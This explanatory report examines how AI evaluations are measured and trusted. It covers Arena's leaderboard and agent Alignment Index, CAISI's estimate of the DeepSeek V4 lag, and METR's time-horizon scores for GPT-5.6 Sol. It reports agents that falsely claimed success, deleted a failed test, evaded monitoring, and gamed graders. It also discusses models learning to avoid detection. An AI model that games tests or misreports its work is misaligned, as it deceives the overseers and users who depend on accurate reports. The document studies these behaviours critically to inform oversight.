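Arena aims to measure what its visitors prefer on prompts they write themselves. Singh and colleagues note that these visitors lean towards software developers, and that one set of 33,000 samples contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none mentioning Chaucer.

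Users' preferences are a poor guide even to accuracy. In July 2026, Arena compared its ratings with a measure of whether the claims in models' answers were true. It found only a weak positive correlation and called the two signals "largely orthogonal", or mostly unrelated. The company now offers a ranking that combines both, but users have to switch it on, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*.

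The votes are even less informative about risk. If someone asks how to make a poison, a clear and complete answer may beat a refusal. Better safeguards could therefore lower a model's rating, and correcting for length or tone would not make the rating an estimate of risk.

In October 2026, Arena launched an Alignment Index based on sessions in which AI agents carry out tasks for users. It tracks unauthorised actions, false attribution of statements or facts, and false claims to have finished work. OpenAI's models took several of the top places, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). These behaviours are much closer to what a regulator needs to know, and reviewers can check them against the session logs. The logs often show whether an agent finished the job, which makes a reference measurement possible.

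Automated measures of agents can be wrong, so that checking is needed. Until October, Arena's rules for detecting failed computer commands counted some correct tests as failures and missed some real errors. Arena replaced the rules with an AI judge, and many models' positions changed. Arena updated its definitions for agents again on 18 November.

The company's finances have also changed. The project already had industry support in 2024, when its original paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), credited Google and Microsoft among its supporters. In September 2025 the company began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that annualised revenue from this service reached $100 million by June 2026. In October, investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation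 Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Arena's paid reports are commissioned evaluations, while its public leaderboard is still independent, but the same company produces both and earns money from developers whose models it ranks. This doesn't show that Arena has changed a score for a customer, but it does give the company a reason to avoid rules that large customers dislike, such as a requirement to publish failed variants. A regulator that relied on the leaderboard would need to know who pays Arena and how many private tests each developer has run.

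A regulator could learn from the underlying data even without using the ratings. Prompts show which languages and tasks official tests leave out. If the ranked and released versions of a model differ sharply, as ordinary users quickly noticed with Llama 4, the regulator has reason to ask the developer what changed. Records of agent sessions can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce. About 2% contained severe cases of overstating success, and a similar share severe cases of evading monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that the conversion was complete.

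## DeepSeek V4: one capability gap, several official and independent estimates

On 24 April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the open-weight model V4 Pro. A week later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier, meaning the most capable publicly released models. CAISI (2026) also said that DeepSeek's own test results implied a lag of only about two months. Other organisations have since published estimates of two to seven months for V4 Pro and similar models.

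CAISI's figure is an official government result because CAISI is part of NIST, which also conducted the face recognition study. DeepSeek published its own scores voluntarily, so they are only a developer's claims.

### Why the lag matters to a regulator

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains that releasing the weights permanently ends these options, because users can remove the safeguards and copy the files. The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses using the strongest closed models, before open-weight models match their hacking abilities.

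OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one of two models whose hacking ability jumped sharply in the UK institute's tests, came out on 23 April 2026. An open model of equal ability would arrive in late August if open models lag by four months, or in late December if they lag by eight.

That calculation treats a past lag as a forecast, which is risky. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, distinguishes the age of the closed models that today's best open model has matched from the time open models will need to match today's best closed model. Nobody can measure the second lag until open models catch up. UK AISI likewise warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of April 2026.

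A model months behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Yet the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covered certain closed frontier models and reportedly no open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

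### How CAISI ran its tests

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It considers two of the benchmarks held-out tests. One is PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. The other is the "semi-private" part of ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. CAISI says it fixed the overall suite in advance and did not pick benchmarks based on their results.

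CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud servers it controlled, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. To rule out set-up errors, it also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. The match suggests that the model was running properly, but the check is limited. Developers' GPQA scores have generally been easy to reproduce, as Epoch's comparison of eight developers showed, and a match can't show that V4 Pro was using its tools as well as it could in the hacking and programming tests.

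For those agentic tests, CAISI gave every model the same simple scaffold and the same limit on tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. The limit was a million "weighted" tokens per task for PortBench and the hacking test, and half a million for SWE-bench Verified. According to a later CAISI evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), output tokens count in full, new input counts at 23%, and all input, including text the model rereads, counts at a further 2%. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 20 million, of which 400,000 are new and the rest are history it rereads at each step. Its weighted total is 200,000 + 92,000 + 400,000 = 692,000, which is within the limit for PortBench but over the limit for SWE-bench Verified.

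Equal token budgets allow a fair comparison of ability, but an attacker is more likely to be limited by money than by tokens. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4 Pro, using the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts help only on tasks that a model can sometimes solve.

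### Item response theory

Nine percentages do not add up to a lag in months. CAISI first combined them into one rating per model, using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. The models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the exam questions. In the simplest version, which CAISI chose, each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

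**p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))**

If ability equals difficulty, then θ − δ is 0 and the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. If ability exceeds difficulty by 1, the chance is 73%. Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so software finds the values that best fit a grid of which models solved which tasks. CAISI used 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including some older ones. Because the difficulties come from the whole grid, the method can compare models that were not all run on the same tests.

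CAISI then converted the abilities into ratings that look like Arena's. GPT-5.5 got 1260 and V4 Pro got 800, each with a 95% confidence interval of ±28. Every 200 points multiply the odds of solving a task by about 3. The gap of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, and 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5, so GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times the odds of V4 Pro on any given task. (CAISI's later report gives the scale as a factor of 10 per 400 points, which makes the answer about 14. The difference is rounding.)

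Odds are easy to misread as chances. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, which means GPT-5.5 would solve it 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it 58% of the time.

The difference in benchmark scores is smaller still, because most benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. For example, if a benchmark had three tasks and V4 Pro's chances of solving them were 1%, 50% and 99%, its average score would be 50%. With 12.5 times the odds on each task, GPT-5.5 would have chances of 11%, 93% and 99.9%, and its average score would be 68%.

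To convert the ratings into a gap in months, CAISI looked for the date when US models had reached V4 Pro's level. The closest match was GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, eight and a half months before V4 Pro. If GPT-5's rating is also about 800, the US frontier rose by roughly 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The margin of ±28 points on V4 Pro's rating then corresponds to only about half a month, so it affects the estimate much less than the choice of tests does.

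### Which tests produce the gap

The table shows CAISI's scores in percent, ordered by the size of GPT-5.5's lead. Opus 4.6 is an Anthropic model from February 2026, and GPT-5.4 mini is a small, cheap OpenAI model from March.

| Test | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 | 39 |
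| PortBench | Software | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 | – | 33 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 | 7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 | 90 | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 | 92 | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 | 0 |

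Three tests produce nearly all of the gap. On the other six, GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by seven points or less, and V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on four. Yet Opus 4.6 is rated 999, about 200 points above V4 Pro. A statistical model that gives each AI a single ability number cannot represent this pattern, because it predicts that the higher-rated AI has better odds on every task. Nathan Lambert, who helps build the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, writes in Interconnects that an average can completely hide one result that is dramatically different from the others.

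The small gaps in mathematics are weak evidence that V4 Pro has caught up there, because every model scored at least 90% on all three tests. PUMaC has only 55 problems, so each is worth almost two points.

DeepSeek may also have trained V4 Pro on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. The results of the two software tests fit this explanation. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 7 points on the public SWE-bench Verified but by 34 on the private PortBench. The PortBench lead is far too large to be chance, since CAISI's later report gives margins of error of 5.4 points for V4 Pro and 2.6 for GPT-5.5.

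However, OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 mini shows almost the same pattern, trailing GPT-5.5 by 8 points on SWE-bench and 37 on PortBench. The largest gap is on the hacking test, which CAISI's later report lists as public. So training on leaked questions can't be the main cause of the whole gap. PortBench and the hacking test may be better at separating the strongest models from slightly weaker ones.

V4 Pro's 32% hacking score also needs caution because it is partly a prediction. CAISI ran the model on only some of the 285 challenges and used item response theory to estimate its results on the rest from the results it had. This is the only hacking score in the table.

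That matters because CAISI gave each domain equal weight. Among these nine tests, the hacking test and ARC-AGI-2 each make up a fifth of the total because each is the only test in its domain, while each mathematics test makes up a fifteenth. The three tests with large gaps make up half the total. In a plain average, which is simpler than CAISI's own calculation, GPT-5.5 leads by 20 points if each domain has equal weight and by about 14 if each test does.

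Weighting each test equally would not be neutral either, since mathematics would make up a third of the total only because CAISI used three mathematics tests. A regulator worried about hacking should look only at the hacking results.

### What others measured

The estimate that DeepSeek was two months behind came from CAISI, not DeepSeek. CAISI noted that V4 Pro's scores in DeepSeek's report looked similar to those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), estimates a longer lag of three to six months. It puts V4 Pro "marginally short" of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on standard reasoning tests. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agents, V4 Pro approached the level of Opus 4.5, a model five months older.

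The shortest lag comes from the Intelligence Index, a composite score published by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. V4 Pro scored 52 and GPT-5.5 scored 60 (Artificial Analysis, *Recent open weights model launches*, 2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* converts a model's score into a lag in months by finding the earliest closed model with the same score. For V4 Pro, that was Claude Sonnet 4.6, released 2.2 months earlier.

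Epoch AI (2026) estimated that open models in general lagged the frontier by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open model with the highest score on its own composite index and calculated how long it had been since the frontier was no better. V4 Pro had no score on the index, so the estimate does not measure that model's lag.

Epoch is generous in deciding when an open model has caught up. It resamples the benchmark results many times, recalculates the index each time, and counts the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored 151.6, against 153.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. Their error ranges overlap widely, so Kimi could still count as having caught up under Epoch's rule. If Epoch had required the open model's actual score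 to be higher, the average lag would have been six months.

The UK institute tested only hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from technically minded novice to expert. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The newsletter Import AI (2026) placed V4 Pro slightly lower on the same results, between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched models four months older.

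UK AISI also ran longer tests in which a model attacks a simulated company network. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new. The institute's headline range of four to seven months therefore leaves out V4 Pro's worst result. UK AISI treats the network tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did no special elicitation.

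More recent estimates cover newer models. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall, implying a six-month lag, and Opus 4.6 on hacking, implying a four-month lag. In September, a Mozilla report put China's open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In October, Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

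| Source and date | Target quantity | Models compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | Rating across five domains | V4 Pro and GPT-5 | 8 |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026 | Standard reasoning tests | V4 Pro and the frontier | 3–6 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, mid-2026 | Artificial Analysis index | V4 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Epoch's general index | Best open and closed models, January to May | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
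| UK AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | V4 Pro, below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Rating across four domains | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking tests | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Epoch's hacking index | GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier | 6–7 |

### Which figures conflict

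Most of these figures can be true at once. CAISI's eight-month estimate for V4 Pro covers five domains, while the UK institute's five-month estimate for the same model covers short hacking tasks. Epoch's four-month estimate is for the best open model at the time and uses a generous rule; the stricter rule halves the difference from CAISI's figure. The UK institute's July estimates and Epoch's October estimates involve different open models and tests, so they don't show that the gap in hacking ability grew over the summer.

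The fall in CAISI's overall estimate of the gap, from eight months to six, also doesn't prove that Chinese models were catching up, because CAISI changed its test suite in between. It added the hacking test ExploitBench and dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of the three tests on which V4 Pro had done badly. GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro on PortBench, scoring 42% to V4 Pro's 44%.

CAISI's estimate of eight months does conflict with the 2.2 months derived from Artificial Analysis, because both describe the general ability of the same model at its highest reasoning setting, in the same spring. The estimates could differ without either party having made a measurement error, since "general ability" has no agreed definition and each chose its own mix of tests. Lambert suspects the Artificial Analysis index is somewhat unrepresentative of the true frontier, though he admits he has no obvious way to improve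 it.

Sources also disagree about whether the gap is growing. *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it peaked near ten months in December 2024 and has since shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months. Part of the disagreement comes from where each trend starts. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, almost ten months after the closed model it matched, and R1 in January 2025, when the lag was about four months. A trend that starts from V3 is therefore likely to show the gap shrinking, while one that starts from R1 is likely to show it growing.

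The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's chart, which shows a widening gap, with the Artificial Analysis index, where the gap has stayed roughly constant. CAISI also says the US lead tends to be about eight months. A steady lag in months becomes a wider gap in points whenever progress speeds up. An eight-month lag equals 240 points when progress is 30 points a month, and 432 points when it is 54 points a month.

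### Secret tests and national interest

Nobody outside CAISI can inspect PortBench's tasks or check its grading. This is a serious weakness, because even careful test-makers make mistakes, as Epoch did with FrontierMath. If some of PortBench's hidden checks reject valid programs written in an unusual style, models that favour that style will score too low.

CAISI defends keeping its questions secret on the grounds that this keeps them out of training data. A public test is easy to check, but its scores become harder to trust as the questions spread. *How far behind are open models?* supports this concern, finding that open models were eight to ten months behind across eight private benchmarks, compared with four to six months across nine public ones. The private figure fits CAISI's estimate well.

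But private tests can exaggerate the gap too. Evaluators who want to protect their questions often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve them badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro on its own servers, which also kept the questions from DeepSeek. But leaked questions may still have skewed the comparison, because testers have to send questions to closed models through the developers' servers, where the developers could in principle see them. ARC Prize acknowledges some risk of leakage for the semi-private puzzles, and any leak would favour the closed models.

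Fixing the suite in advance answers the charge that CAISI picked tests that V4 Pro happened to fail. It is a weaker answer to the charge that CAISI chose subjects in which Chinese models were already known to be weak, since it had evaluated earlier DeepSeek models in 2025. CAISI's write-up also contains no dated public record of the commitment. CAISI could easily publish the list of tests before the next model appears, and it could release old PortBench tasks once it has replaced them.

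The Decoder writes that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and American officials have used its results politically. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found in July that Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, was significantly worse at hacking than the best models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the result. According to InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the panic over Kimi had to stop and that light regulation was working.

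An evaluator's stake in the answer is a reason to check its results, and some checks support CAISI. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, a finding unfavourable to American companies. It also estimated a gap of only four months for GLM-5.2 on hacking, and the UK institute, using its own short tasks, matched that model to Opus 4.6, as CAISI had. The US and UK governments are allies, so their agreement may not persuade a Chinese developer.

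The joint test of Kimi K3 was easier for outsiders to check because it included ExploitBench, a public benchmark built by university researchers. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. The institutes had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public versions might score lower. The test still needs careful repetition, because GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% in the joint report but 21.4% in CAISI's report earlier the same month. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and try to find out why the scores differ.

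## GPT-5.6 Sol: three scores from one independent test

On 26 June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, published three very different scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All three came from the same run of the same tasks. Sol had cheated in some of its attempts, and the score depended on how METR counted those attempts. METR (2026) considers none of the three a robust measurement.

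### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* as a more intuitive scale than benchmark percentages. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for eight hours.

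METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. In the original set, one task took a person three seconds (picking out a type of file), another 56 minutes (writing a script to convert data) and another eight hours (speeding up a program that tests trading strategies). A model then attempts each task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Software fits a curve to the results:

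**p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))**

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the S-shaped function that CAISI used for DeepSeek V4. CAISI's software estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results, whereas METR uses the time a person needs.

Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6. The curve then predicts a success rate of 82% on one-hour tasks, 66% on four-hour tasks, 50% on 12-hour tasks and 30% on 48-hour tasks.

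The number of hours in the time horizon depends on whose time METR measures. When Kwa and colleagues compared people fixing problems in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The horizon is closer to what a new hire could do in that time than to what an experienced employee could. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring.

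### Three ways to count cheating

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | More than 270 | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task six times. It solves the task honestly once, fails honestly once and cheats four times. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR discards those attempts and 83% if cheating counts as success.

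Each way of scoring cheating measures something different. Counting it as failure measures how often the model solves the task by permitted means when it could also cheat. That probably understates the model's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if cheating had been impossible.

If cheating counts as success, the score measures how often the model satisfies the grader by any means. Finding a flaw in a test can take skill, but it may be much easier than doing the task, which was supposed to take a person 16 hours, so that time no longer describes the work the model did.

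Discarding the attempts can bias the estimate if cheating is related to difficulty. If a model cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining attempts come disproportionately from tasks it could solve, and the estimate is too high. Discarding also removes data where METR has the least. If the model cheats on all six attempts at a task, METR can't tell whether it could have done the work. This happened with several of the long tasks, which were the informative ones, because Sol's results on five-minute tasks are little help in determining whether its horizon is 10 hours or 100.

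### Too few long tasks

The suite METR used for Sol has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more, as METR (2026) reported when it introduced the suite in January. Only five of those 31 have measured human times, and the times for the rest are estimates. Five tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and none takes more than 30. A horizon of 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, is therefore an extrapolation to nine times the length of the longest task.

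A simplified calculation shows how unstable such an extrapolation is. Assume that a model attempts five 16-hour tasks, that β is fixed at 0.6, and that the curve has to pass through the observed success rate. Rearranging the formula gives:

h = 16 × (p / (1 − p))^(1/0.6)

h is about 31 hours if the model solves three of the five tasks and about 161 hours if it solves four, so one more solved task multiplies the estimate by about five. METR fits its curve to all the tasks, so a single result normally has a smaller effect than this, but few other results constrain the curve at its upper end.

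METR calculates its intervals by randomly resampling its task families, tasks and attempts many times and refitting the curve each time. Some samples happen to contain few failures on long tasks, which makes the estimated horizon much longer. This is why the interval for the 71-hour estimate extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

Cheating made this problem worse but did not cause it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in February, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

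The shape of the fitted curve can also lower a model's estimated horizon when its results improve. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, so it dropped to 50% success at a longer task length. When METR used only private tasks, the estimate fell to about seven hours, mostly because the model had done very well on a few public ones.

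Outside researchers have found further weaknesses in the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend across models is much more reliable than any single model's horizon.

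### Cheating compared with sensor error

CAISI has looked for cheating in its own past tests of agents. Hamin and Edelman, who work there, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test implements it, in a way that invalidates the measurement. They distinguish two kinds. In solution contamination, the model gets information that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring to get credit without doing the intended work.

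| CAISI test | Kind of cheating | Attempts that succeeded by cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | Solution contamination | At least 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Solution contamination | At least 0.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Grader gaming | At least 0.2 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking, internal version) | Grader gaming | At least 4.8 |

These are minimum rates because CAISI's search may have missed cases. The three lowest would barely affect a benchmark score. The 4.8% rate could change a ranking if some models cheated more than others. The effect also depends on which tasks the models cheat on. A few cases among hundreds of short tasks would hardly change a time horizon, but the same number among the longest tasks could multiply it.

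METR says it detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold, but its summary gives no percentage. METR looks for cheating with AI models, keyword searches and human reviewers, and OpenAI also gave it access to Sol's raw reasoning. Any cheating these checks missed would count as success, so even the 11.3-hour score could be too high.

A formula can correct a PurpleAir sensor partly because neither the sensor nor the air reacts to the test. An AI agent can inspect the test environment, find a weakness and choose a different way to pass, so the error depends on the model as well as the test. METR reported that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment.

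This makes it hard to correct scores for cheating. If reviewers found that cheating had inflated one model's score by 10%, that figure might not apply to the next model, which could cheat more or on different tasks. METR believes that prompts and the wording of instructions also affect how often a model cheats, so a second evaluator could find a different rate with the same model. Keeping tasks private, as in a held-out test, doesn't stop a model from exploiting the software that runs them. Evaluators can repair the faulty tasks and run them again, but that produces a new measurement rather than a correction of the old one.

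### Judging OpenAI's threshold without a reliable score

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy on dangerous capabilities, including AI self-improvement. The framework's highest level is "Critical". METR concluded that Sol did not reach that level and would not enable fully automated AI research and development.

Since METR did not trust its time horizon estimates for Sol, it relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks.

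The benchmark scores came from OpenAI, Sol's developer, and cheating may have affected them too. OpenAI's own report on the model acknowledged cases of cheating on tasks and fabricated research results, according to R&D World. But cheating raises scores, so if Sol's were inflated and still not far above its rivals', a sudden leap in ability is less likely. Weak elicitation would be more worrying because it could hide a leap, and METR could not rule it out from OpenAI's scores alone.

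Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours some four and a half months before METR's report on Sol. METR had estimated that horizons doubled every 131 days, based on models since 2023, or every 89 days, based on models since 2024. At those rates, a frontier model in late June would have a horizon of roughly 25 to 35 hours, which lies between the estimates of 11.3 and 71 hours. That range is a sensible starting guess, but the earlier trend is poor evidence that Sol followed it, and the test that should have checked the guess had failed.

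METR's argument also holds only if the best existing models are well short of the threshold. If they were close, a slightly better model could reach it. In June the margin was probably large enough for rough evidence to suffice, because even a 71-hour horizon on tidy software tasks would fall well short of showing that a model could run a research programme. So METR's conclusion was reasonable, but it was an expert judgement based largely on OpenAI's data.

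Being "no better than its rivals" is less reassuring now than it was in June, because progress at one rival appears to have sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI, which differs from OpenAI's. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally and had no part in METR's study.

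METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring, because Sol misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI's monitoring caught it. METR thought the monitoring would therefore probably catch more serious problems too, but this follows only if serious misbehaviour is about as easy to see as cheating on a test. METR acknowledged this difficulty and warned that if future models misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection. It added that a conventional test before release could not settle the question, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

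### OpenAI's right to approve the text

METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review covered confidential information, not conclusions about risk. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review, and that it could freely publish anything based only on information that is now public.

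OpenAI would still have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". METR calls the evaluation independent, but OpenAI's contractual control over part of the text makes it partly commissioned. An earlier METR report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the same terms.

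METR's later work with Anthropic had different terms. METR (2026) disclosed that it assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. For the larger study of research at the company, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check the reasoning.

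### What a regulator should record

The interval of 5 to 40 hours around Sol's 11.3-hour score doesn't include the uncertainty about whether to count cheating as failure, which is larger than the uncertainty it does cover. A regulator who can record only one score would still be tempted to choose 11.3 hours, because it comes from METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, and has the narrower of the two published intervals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that this score would put Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6.

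The main entry should be "no reliable estimate", which is different from a low estimate or a test that nobody ran. The three scores should appear below it, each with an explanation of how it treats cheating. OpenAI supplied two versions of Sol, so the record should also state which version produced the scores, along with the scaffold, the instructions and the number of cheating attempts at each task length. METR's view on the "Critical" threshold should have a separate entry that labels it a judgement and lists the evidence that came from OpenAI.

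Regulators can still use unreliable scores to answer some questions. If a rule applied to models with horizons above four hours, it would probably cover Sol under any of the three treatments, since the lowest interval starts at five. If the limit were 50 hours, Sol would fall below it under the usual treatment and above it under the other two, so the regulator would need a new test with repaired tasks. The cheating itself also matters, because customers who give an agent real work need to know whether it will fake the result.

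### METR's later measurements

METR released an update to its capability tests on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities models need for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. With human scoring, models have no automatic grader to exploit, but scoring is slower and people can disagree or be fooled.

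Another approach is to measure how much a model helps people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up. This pilot used one task, so the speed-up on other research work could be quite different.

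## Tests of safeguards and counts of harm: single failures and estimated rates

People who argue about AI safeguards often confuse two kinds of claim. An existence claim is that a failure can happen, such as a chatbot helping someone plan an attack. A rate claim is that the failure happens with a certain frequency, such as once in 200 attempts. One confirmed success proves an existence claim, and no number of unsuccessful attempts can disprove it. A rate claim requires a count of all the attempts and some reason to think that they resemble the ones that matter.

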